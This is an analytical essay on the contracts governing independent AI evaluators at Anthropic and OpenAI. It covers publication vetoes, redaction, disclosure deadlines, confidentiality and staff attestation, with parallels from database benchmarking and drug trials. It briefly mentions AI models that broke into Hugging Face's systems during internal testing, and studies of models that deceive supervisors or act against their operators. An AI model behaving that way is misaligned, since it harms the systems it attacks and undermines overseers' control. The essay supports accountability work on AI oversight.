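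### What the AI companies have agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a new arrangement for embedded METR staff. It said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. METR's review of 20 October still appeared under the older terms, which let Anthropic block publication entirely, though it did not do so.

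The first real test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's eleven weeks at the company ended on 29 October, so the report came out seven days later. Anthropic made heavy use of its power to cut passages but did not delay the report.

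OpenAI has also moved away from the approval clause that appeared in its 2025 excerpts, though less clearly. Under the agreements of November 2026, the four embedded assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may request a delay. Although an evaluator can formally refuse, it may find this awkward if it hopes to return for a second phase, especially if the contract does not define a reasonable length for the delay. Transluce's summary of its terms gives no maximum.

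Under its terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Dong's contract had no such limit. Apollo's limit is useful because OpenAI must give some other reason for a cut, but it will be hard to enforce where an unfavourable finding also rests on confidential evidence.

Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, which is the strictest term any of the four has disclosed. It will test at least one such model. It otherwise controls the text of its report, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee.

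OpenAI has a commercial reason for this bar, because competitors would learn from published results how capable an unannounced model is and perhaps when to expect it. Sending the committee a copy also ensures that people with authority over the company will hear of anything alarming. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public has a stake in internal models too. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still undergoing internal tests. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the committee but not publish the result.

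The ban probably limits Transluce less than it would limit an evaluator studying the models themselves, because Transluce studies the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. If one of these tests fails to detect deception in an internal model, it may well fail on a released model too, and Transluce could publish that result. An evaluator who wanted to report that an internal model deceives its supervisors would have no such substitute.

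A bar like this could also expire. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, whether a model is non-public depends on its status on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so a launch can take the results outside that definition. But the definition covers individual versions and snapshots, so a checkpoint that is never released would stay secret indefinitely. Transluce does not say whether a launch would lift its own bar. The follow-up planned for 2027 would be a good time to agree that it does, and to set a date after which Transluce may describe serious findings about models that OpenAI never releases.

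### Database licences that forbid benchmarks

Software companies have restricted publication of test results since the 1980s, even though their customers had far less reason than an AI evaluator to expect secrecy. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, reportedly called DeWitt's department head to demand that the university fire him. Oracle then added a licence term prohibiting customers from disclosing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied the term, which programmers now call a DeWitt clause.

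The clauses let a database vendor approve flattering test results and refuse the rest, regardless of how well the tests were done. Vendors argue, correctly, that an incompetent or hostile tester can make any database look slow by configuring it badly. AI developers have a similar worry that an evaluator will misread an odd result.

Unlike most chilling effects, this one is visible in published research. Academics who compare commercial databases often disguise the products under names such as "DBMS-X". They can still publish the measurements and the technical lesson, but a customer can't use the paper to choose a product, and other researchers can't easily repeat the test. A similar compromise would work badly for AI models. Regulators and customers would learn very little about whom to question from a report that an unnamed model from an unnamed company deceives its supervisors.

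These clauses have also weakened without much harm to the industry. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a notice that prohibited publishing reviews and benchmark results without its consent. The judge found the wording deceptive, so the decision did not outlaw DeWitt clauses in general. Amazon's cloud terms allow customers to publish benchmarks if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its ban on publishing benchmarks. Conditions like Amazon's address unfair tests directly, because a vendor that objects to a configuration can rerun the test with a better one and publish the result.

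OpenAI's approval clause works most like Oracle's when it applies to models already on sale. If read literally, the clause covers everything an evaluator wants to publish from its work under the contract, including results about models that the public can use by then. Little about how those models behave is left to keep secret.

### How much time a developer needs

Developers want time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Constantin lists time for repairs among the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September 2026. The request is reasonable, and security researchers have long accepted it, usually with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to the companies affected, normally allows 45.

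Some AI evaluators have set their own deadlines. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally gives a developer up to 60 days to address a security vulnerability in a publicly available system. Transluce and the developer may agree to extend this period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability. The period applies only to vulnerabilities that are reproducible, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific and feasible technical fix.

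Transluce does not promise the same notice for what it calls behavioural flaws, such as deception, manipulation or flattery of users. It decides case by case, partly on whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw within the notice period. Some of these flaws, including flattery, are unsolved scientific problems that a developer is unlikely to solve in 60 days, and customers could use the information in the meantime to choose a safer product. This distinction seems right, and it considerably weakens the case for delay, because much of what embedded evaluators study at OpenAI is behavioural.

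A fixed deadline therefore addresses the developers' argument fairly well when the flaw can be fixed, because it gives engineers time to repair it before publication and a reason to hurry. It works less well when a repair takes longer than expected, or when the report contains dangerous information that no repair can make safe, such as a method for making a pathogen. In these cases the evaluator can publish the conclusion on time and leave out the dangerous detail, as Transluce's policy allows, so the developer rarely needs to hold back the whole report.

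Any binding agreement that Transluce signs in return for privileged access overrides the policy, and the policy's 60-day limit applies only to systems that the public can already use. An evaluator working inside a developer's offices is therefore protected only by its contract, which has to include the deadline.

Checking facts takes less time than repairing software. Anthropic reviewed a long and sensitive METR report within a week of the end of fieldwork, though it may have seen drafts earlier. A company can also correct mistakes after publication, as developers do with their own claims. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed benchmark scores for two competing or older models more than once around its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody suggested that OpenAI should have needed Anthropic's written approval to publish a mathematics test score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, even though the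 score fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% by the next day.

### An illustration of the timing

The effect of a delay depends on how soon the next model arrives. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra 70 days later, on 3 September. This is only one interval, and it is approximate because it starts from a news report of a planned limited release.

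In this invented example, an evaluator finishes its fieldwork on day 0, the day the model launches, and the model's successor launches on day 70. The evaluator takes seven days to write its report, and the developer uses its whole review period. The last two columns show what happens if the developer asks for changes and the revised draft starts a second review period of the same length.

| Review period | Report appears | Time left before the successor | Report appears after a second review | Time left before the successor |
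|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 21 | 49 days | Day 35 | 35 days |
| 30 days | Day 37 | 33 days | Day 67 | 3 days |
| 60 days | Day 67 | 3 days | Day 127 | None; 57 days late |

A 60-day review takes up nearly all the time during which the model described in a report is still the developer's newest. Two 30-day reviews take just as long, so a rule about whether the developer can review second drafts can matter as much as the length of each review. American funders of biomedical research have treated 30 to 60 days as a reasonable delay, but a drug usually stays on the market for many years, so a two-month wait makes little difference to a paper about it.

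For tests before release, the relevant deadline is the launch. If writing again takes seven days, an evaluator under a 14-day review would have to finish its fieldwork 21 days before launch for the public to have the report in time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Under similar conditions, the developer would have the findings before the model went on sale, but none of the three review periods would let outsiders read them by then. Reports on a company's monitoring or training practices usually stay relevant longer than reports on one model, so a 30-day review harms them less.

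### Whether an unused veto still chills

No AI developer is publicly known to have used a veto to suppress an evaluator's report. Several evaluators have said that developer review did not change their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues said this of their October review, and Sato, commenting for METR on its GPT-5 report, wrote that OpenAI's review affected neither the conclusions nor the tone. METR has also published critical findings, including its judgement that Anthropic had not supported its case on automated research.

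This is evidence against the strongest fears, but it is weaker than it appears. The published reports are the ones that nobody vetoed, and if a developer had blocked another, the evaluator might well have had to keep that confidential. A developer also rarely has reason to veto a mild report. Jurkovic and colleagues called theirs relatively lightweight and based it solely on a document that Anthropic had written. Dong's approval clause also looked harmless for several years, until her results threatened sales of Synthroid.

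Readers cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects what the evaluator found or whether the evaluator softened the draft before the developer reviewed it, to avoid a dispute. This makes the report less credible even if no evaluator does so. It also hurts the developer, which gave the evaluator access partly to obtain a favourable judgement that people would believe.

The drug-trial researchers got further because ethics committees had kept a protocol for every trial they approved, including the trials that never reached a journal. Kasenda and colleagues found that only 268 of the 432 trials with a readable agreement, or 62%, had led to a publication. They knew how many trials were unpublished but could not show how many of those a sponsor had blocked, since researchers also abandon trials because they recruit too few patients or lose interest. Nobody keeps a comparable list of AI evaluations.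 Developers and evaluators could create one by announcing each engagement when it begins, as Transluce and OpenAI did in November 2026, with a date by which the public should expect a report.

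## Redaction and the right to say what was removed

A developer that gives up its veto usually keeps the right to redact certain information from a report. How much readers lose depends mainly on how the contract defines that information. Nearly everything an evaluator learns in an embedded assessment is non-public, so a developer that can redact anything non-public can remove almost all the evidence and leave little more than the conclusions. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came close to this.

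### What a redaction clause has to settle

The narrowest kind of clause lists everything the developer may remove. The list might include figures for computing power, details of a model's design, unfixed security flaws and personal information about staff. A broader clause covers a whole class of information. Transluce agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment.

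Developers have a fair argument for the broader clause. A list drafted at signing may omit whatever later turns out to be most sensitive, because nobody yet knows what the evaluator will find. Figures that are harmless separately may also reveal a secret together. For example, a rival that knows how many chips a company used and for how long can estimate the size of a training run. But under the broader clause, the developer only has to show that a passage isn't already public, not that it is dangerous or valuable. A contract could keep the closed list and add a category for unforeseen secrets, provided the developer explains each use of it in writing so that the evaluator has a specific reason to accept or dispute.

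The contract also has to specify what happens if the developer doesn't respond. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, describes an exercise with four companies in early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, then kept non-public evidence out of the public report until the company approved its release. Under a redaction system with a deadline, evidence stays in unless the company objects in time. Both systems can protect the same secrets, but requiring approval means the evaluator has to chase the developer for answers.

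It is harder to settle in advance whether an unfavourable finding can be redacted. Terms like Apollo Research's rule out cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the developer can usually give another reason, such as that the evidence is confidential. One practical test is whether the developer has published the same kind of information when it was flattering. A company that has advertised its good internal test scores can't easily claim that unfavourable ones are trade secrets.

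Reviewers have so far been able to publish unfavourable findings. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. This is mildly encouraging, but most of the criticism concerned the reasoning in Anthropic's own risk report, so the company had little to redact. The November assessment relied much more on confidential information.

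### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones. To find out how much this was speeding up Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Some of this material would be worth a lot to a competitor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists data on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR's own account, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes, adds benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

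*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

The published report is about 100 pages long. Most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised it.

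Much of the public argument for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

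METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

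The redactions affected METR's three main conclusions unequally.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | The benchmark trend, its error range and the alternative analyses | Unpublished evidence that METR also relied on |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up | METR's explanation and some comments from staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
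| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration within a year | METR's stated conclusion | The analysis of particular bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

An outsider can therefore check the headline number fairly well and see how uncertain it is. The forecast is much harder to check, and it is arguably what governments need most, since they have to decide how soon to act. Some of the evidence that was not redacted is also weak. METR could report informal polls in which employees estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence, and they don't measure how fast the company's models improve.

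### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press reports, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated the claim.

Anthropic gave METR a less reassuring private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to estimate the speed-up from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

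The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic suspected that its estimate was high. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and had no hint that the company considered a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which few people would have guessed from the public wording.

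Anthropic could have removed the figures in this comparison as non-public information, because they came from a private document. It cut a great deal from METR's work that autumn but let METR publish this finding, which made Anthropic's own public report look evasive. This suggests that Anthropic was not mainly using its redaction right to avoid embarrassment, although outsiders cannot rule out that the removed passages contained something worse.

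### What readers can infer from a limits statement

In a limits statement, an evaluator tells readers what it could not see, what the developer redacted and how this affects the conclusions. METR calls its short version a redaction summary, and its terms for the November assessment gave it the right to publish one. Without such a right, a confidentiality clause could stop an evaluator from mentioning the redactions, and readers would assume they had the whole report. Readers of the Danish drug trials from the 1990s had a similar problem, because none of the journal articles disclosed the sponsors' powers over publication.

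The most useful statements about redactions list what was removed. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato wrote that METR had redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, and details of a checklist of assurances. A reader can decide whether each item might matter. The context about the interim report probably doesn't, but a researcher who studies deception might well want the longer extracts.

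For its exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers can infer that METR knew of no unmarked omission that would have changed its conclusions, but not how much each company cut or whether the missing material would matter for a different question. METR was studying whether AI agents might act against the companies that run them, so someone worried about biological weapons might have wanted different passages.

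A statement that nothing was cut can also mislead. Jurkovic and colleagues could say that nothing was cut from their October review, but they had worked only from Anthropic's own risk report, so readers can't tell from that statement whether Anthropic had left evidence out of the report.

The November statement is the most alarming of these. It shows how heavily the conclusions depend on evidence readers can't see, which is a reason to hold them less firmly but not to revise them in either direction. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. This may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another scientist with the full text might have been less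 convinced than METR.

METR's May review offers a better template for such statements, although redaction was not the issue there. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but that it agreed after considering other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator could do the same for redactions by stating each conclusion twice, once based on all the evidence and once based only on the published evidence. The difference would show readers how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust, without requiring the evaluator to describe any confidential information.

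Statements about a finding's limits also tend to disappear when other people repeat the finding. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks or that most of the best evidence was missing. Evaluators can put the most important limit in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that a journalist would have to remove it deliberately.

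Evaluators have mostly written these statements in their own way, which makes them hard to compare. Transluce will document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. A shared standard makes it easier to notice what an evaluator has left out. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template with a similar purpose, in which auditors report on six features of an audit's method and context and must give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

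*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's innovation and industry department, explains that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because their positions and interests differ. It argues for general principles that would make their results easier to compare. Apollo Research has published a framework that centres on publicly reported assessments of specific claims and uses the term "meta-transparency" for openness about the conditions of an assessment.

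None of these forms helps much if the contract prevents the evaluator from filling them in. An evaluator that plans to use AEF-1 should therefore get the right to do so written into the contract at signing, before either party knows which answers will be awkward.

### Who decides when the parties disagree

Even if an evaluator accepts that a developer can protect its secrets, the two may disagree about whether a particular passage contains any. Under Transluce's terms, disputes about redactions follow the same process as disputes about access and can go as far as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings.

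This lets the committee compare the full findings with the published version and see what kind of material OpenAI removed, which ordinary readers cannot do. An executive who knows that board members may make this comparison has less reason to cut a passage merely because it is embarrassing. But the terms that Transluce has published set no deadline for the committee's decision and do not require it to give reasons or make its conclusion public. The pilot lasts only six weeks, so if a dispute is not settled quickly, Transluce may have to either publish with the disputed cuts or publish late. A contract can avoid this by setting a short deadline and specifying whether the passage stays in if no decision is made by then.

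For its August risk report, Anthropic tried an unusual check on its own redactions. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes, and the model's response began with a disclosure of its own conflict of interest. A check like this is quick and can cover more material than a human reviewer could read. But Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to do with its answer, so the check can at best supplement an outside one.

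An outside evaluator can similarly check redactions if it sees the uncut text. METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages missing from the public version, so it could judge whether those cuts hid anything important. The 1.97 calculation also came from reading a private version. When the cuts are to the evaluator's own report, someone else has to check them.

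### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report of the November assessment. He gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

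Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White said the omitted information was confidential, highly commercially sensitive, and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

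The admission is candid, but White gave one general reason for all the redactions, so the committee could not tell whether some were better justified than others. Explaining each redaction would not necessarily have exposed the secrets. Anthropic could have said, for instance, that one passage contained figures for training compute and another contained a forecast for an unreleased model.

Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be shown in confidence to a parliamentary committee.

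This reply answers most of White's stated objection, which was about what other developers would learn. Anthropic might still reasonably worry that a committee could leak the text, or that legislatures elsewhere would ask for the same treatment, but White raised neither concern in the letter. A contract could name the public bodies that may read a full report in confidence and the security rules they must follow, so that the developer would know who might see the evidence before it gave the evaluator access.

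### The case for public evidence, and the reply

Confidential disclosure would help legislators, but it would not satisfy Cotra of METR, who published a case for open evidence about six weeks before the November assessment appeared. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute and the field has no shared standards to audit against. Cotra argues that the field first needs much more concrete evidence about the risks, and that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie but should not also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

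Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which rarely happens in private because sharing such detail with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have much to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from moving quickly, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

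Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions of intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can, but no reader could do that with the November assessment.

Developers defend redaction as a way to prevent misuse and protect trade secrets. For both reasons, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions, instead of publishing everything itself. The misuse argument is strong when the redacted text describes an unrepaired flaw in a monitoring system. It does little to explain the November redactions, because the two public explanations, Anthropic's to METR and White's to Parliament, were about other AI developers.

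The trade-secret argument is partly about safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster. Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, and publishing instructions for faster research would work against that. Somebody who fears a race between AI companies could support some of these cuts without caring about Anthropic's profits. But the cuts also benefit Anthropic commercially, and Byrne saw the company's reasoning as a sign that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't tell whether a given cut was made for safety, for commercial reasons or for both.

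Cotra and the developers disagree most directly about what rivals should learn. Cotra wants reports detailed enough for competitors to copy, while Anthropic redacts details because competitors might copy them. Both aims can be met when a report's safety lessons can be separated from its lessons about building better models. That is usually possible in a study of whether a model deceives its supervisors, or of a monitoring failure that the company has since repaired. It usually isn't possible in a study of how fast a company's research is accelerating, because the evidence about risk consists of the company's training results and research methods. The November assessment is therefore close to the worst case for redaction, and developers would be mistaken to treat it as a precedent for reports on other subjects.

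Even in this hard case, there are options between publishing the evidence and hiding it. An evaluator could report a training metric as a percentage of its earlier value, which would show the trend without revealing the underlying figure. A second group of scientists could read the full text in confidence and say publicly whether the conclusions follow. That would test the evaluator's judgement, although competitors would learn nothing about safety from it. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions to get the report at all, but also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

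Contracts could also give redactions an expiry date. Anthropic's training metrics from October 2026 will be much less useful to a rival once Anthropic has released several newer models. Scientists could still use them to check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and by then they would also know whether METR's forecast of further acceleration had come true.

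## Confidentiality, staff interviews and reports of danger

A confidentiality clause is broader than a redaction right, which applies only to a report. It covers anything else an evaluator might say about the developer, including in a conference talk or a phone call to a regulator, and it usually remains in force after the work ends. Developers need such a clause because they would not show outsiders their incident logs if the outsiders could repeat what they read. But the clause can also stop an evaluator who has found a serious risk from warning third parties exposed to it.

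### The parts of the clause

What an evaluator must keep secret depends on how the contract defines confidential information. Some confidentiality agreements protect only documents that the owner has marked as secret, and require the owner to confirm anything said aloud in writing. The supplier form in the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 has neither condition. It covers any "information, materials or knowledge" about the company that the evaluator obtains while providing its services, including casual spoken remarks. The evaluator also may not use the information for any purpose other than those services. Read literally, this would stop it from using a weakness it learned about at OpenAI to design a better test for another company, even if it told nobody where the idea came from.

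The usual exceptions to confidentiality cover information that the developer has no fair claim to keep secret. OpenAI's supplier form exempts facts that are public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator rightfully had beforehand, or that it received from someone free to share them. The form for researchers also exempts anything the evaluator developed independently. This matters to organisations that study several companies' models, because they will often have had an idea before a developer shows it to them. But the evaluator must be able to document that the people who developed the idea had no access to OpenAI's information. This may be hard for a small organisation, where the same few researchers may do both the independent work and the work for OpenAI. Dated notes from before an engagement would at least help them show what they already knew.

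The researcher form also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The evaluator must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. These terms are common and work reasonably well for a subpoena. They don't help an evaluator who wants to volunteer a warning, because they cover only required disclosures. None of the excerpts has an exception for danger, though the full contracts may contain one.

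Only the researcher form limits the confidentiality duty to two years. That limit has an exception for trade secrets, which broadly covers facts that have commercial value because a company takes care to keep them secret. A training method clearly qualifies. It is harder to argue that a safety monitor's failure is a trade secret, but an evaluator who disagreed with the developer about this might have to risk a lawsuit to settle the question.

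Some agreements make their own existence secret. In a 2024 passage quoted by Willison, the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later released former staff from these terms. The terms applied to employees, but if an evaluator's contract imposed the same secrecy, readers could not tell that the contract was the reason for the evaluator's silence about a company.

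OpenAI's confidentiality terms for evaluators have become less strict. The supplier form made the agreement's terms confidential, but in November 2026 OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo called this an essential part of the pilot. A developer may still want to keep an engagement secret for a few weeks, since news of an outside test can reveal that a launch is near.

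METR uses codenames to keep this kind of secret even from most of its own staff. It has particular reason to be careful because it holds secrets from several competing companies at once. Such precautions leave fewer people who could leak something, but also fewer colleagues who could notice that a finding was alarming or that the team had misread it.

### Nancy Olivieri's warning to her patients

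Medicine's best-known dispute over a confidentiality clause began at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist, was testing deferiprone on patients with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. These patients need regular transfusions, which overload the body with iron, and deferiprone helps remove it. The drug company Apotex sponsored the research. Its 1993 contract for one of the trials required all information from the trial to be kept secret until a year after the contract ended, unless Apotex agreed in writing to its disclosure.

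In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, who could then accumulate dangerous amounts of iron. Apotex disputed her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients, and she prepared a revised information form. Apotex then ended the trials and warned her that it would take legal action if she disclosed the risk to patients or anyone else. She told the patients anyway. In 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug was worsening liver scarring, and disclosed it despite further legal warnings. She and her colleagues published their findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998.

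The first inquiry, which the hospital commissioned and Arnold Naimark led, went partly against Olivieri. In 1998 it criticised her for failing to report the liver risk promptly to the ethics board. In 2001 an independent committee set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that this criticism was based on incorrect testimony. It concluded that Olivieri had been obliged to tell her patients about the risk, that Apotex should not have threatened her for doing so, and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to support her effectively. Ontario's medical regulator cleared her the same year.

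European and American regulators later approved deferiprone for some patients whom the older treatments did not help enough, and specialists kept arguing about Olivieri's liver finding. But the case for disclosure did not depend on her being right about the drug. Patients were deciding whether to keep taking it, so they needed to hear about a plausible risk while the evidence was still uncertain, and Apotex could have told them why it disagreed.

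In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted a policy of refusing contracts that let a sponsor stop researchers from telling participants about risks. The main US body that accredits research institutions' protections for human subjects requires their contracts to make sponsors report findings that could affect participants' safety. Terms like these let a sponsor keep its data confidential for a time, but researchers do not need the sponsor's consent to give a safety warning. An AI contract could make the same distinction between confidential data and safety warnings.

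Olivieri spoke out despite her confidentiality clause, but the clause exposed her to years of legal conflict. Nobody knows how many researchers with similar clauses and weaker evidence decided to say nothing.

### Attestation of what staff say

AI evaluators interview people who may tell them about a danger. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar it from publishing anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols for embedded assessments, which suggests that it did not write the rule only for Apollo.

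In an invented example, an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a safety monitor for two weeks in July. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can look for the gap and report it without asking anyone. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's statement, Apollo can publish it as confirmed by the company, and readers will trust it more than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal but not what the engineer said.

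OpenAI has good reasons for wanting this rule. Engineers speculate, misremember and make jokes, and few of them know a whole system. Newspapers often look for a second source before printing an insider's claim for much the same reason. Staff may also talk more freely if they know a careless remark won't appear in a public report.

However, asking for an attestation reveals to the company what the evaluator has heard. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, so managers could often guess who the source was. An evaluator may decide not to ask, to protect that person, and then cannot report that the company refused to attest. Evaluators could reduce this problem by requesting attestations in batches that mix statements from interviews with statements from documents, so that no single request points to one employee.

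The right to report a refusal is also more useful when the evaluator can give details. A reader learns far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm that the monitor ran throughout July" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation". Apollo's summary does not specify which of these statements Apollo could publish, or how long OpenAI has to answer a request. A contract could let the evaluator describe the subject of each request and could treat silence after, say, ten working days as a refusal.

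Independent proof is better, but it requires deeper access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Under the rule Apollo later accepted, evaluators in that position would have needed OpenAI to confirm much of what its engineers told them about the infrastructure. A narrow access clause therefore makes the same attestation clause more restrictive.

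### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees have a recent reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

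OpenAI's account was less specific. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

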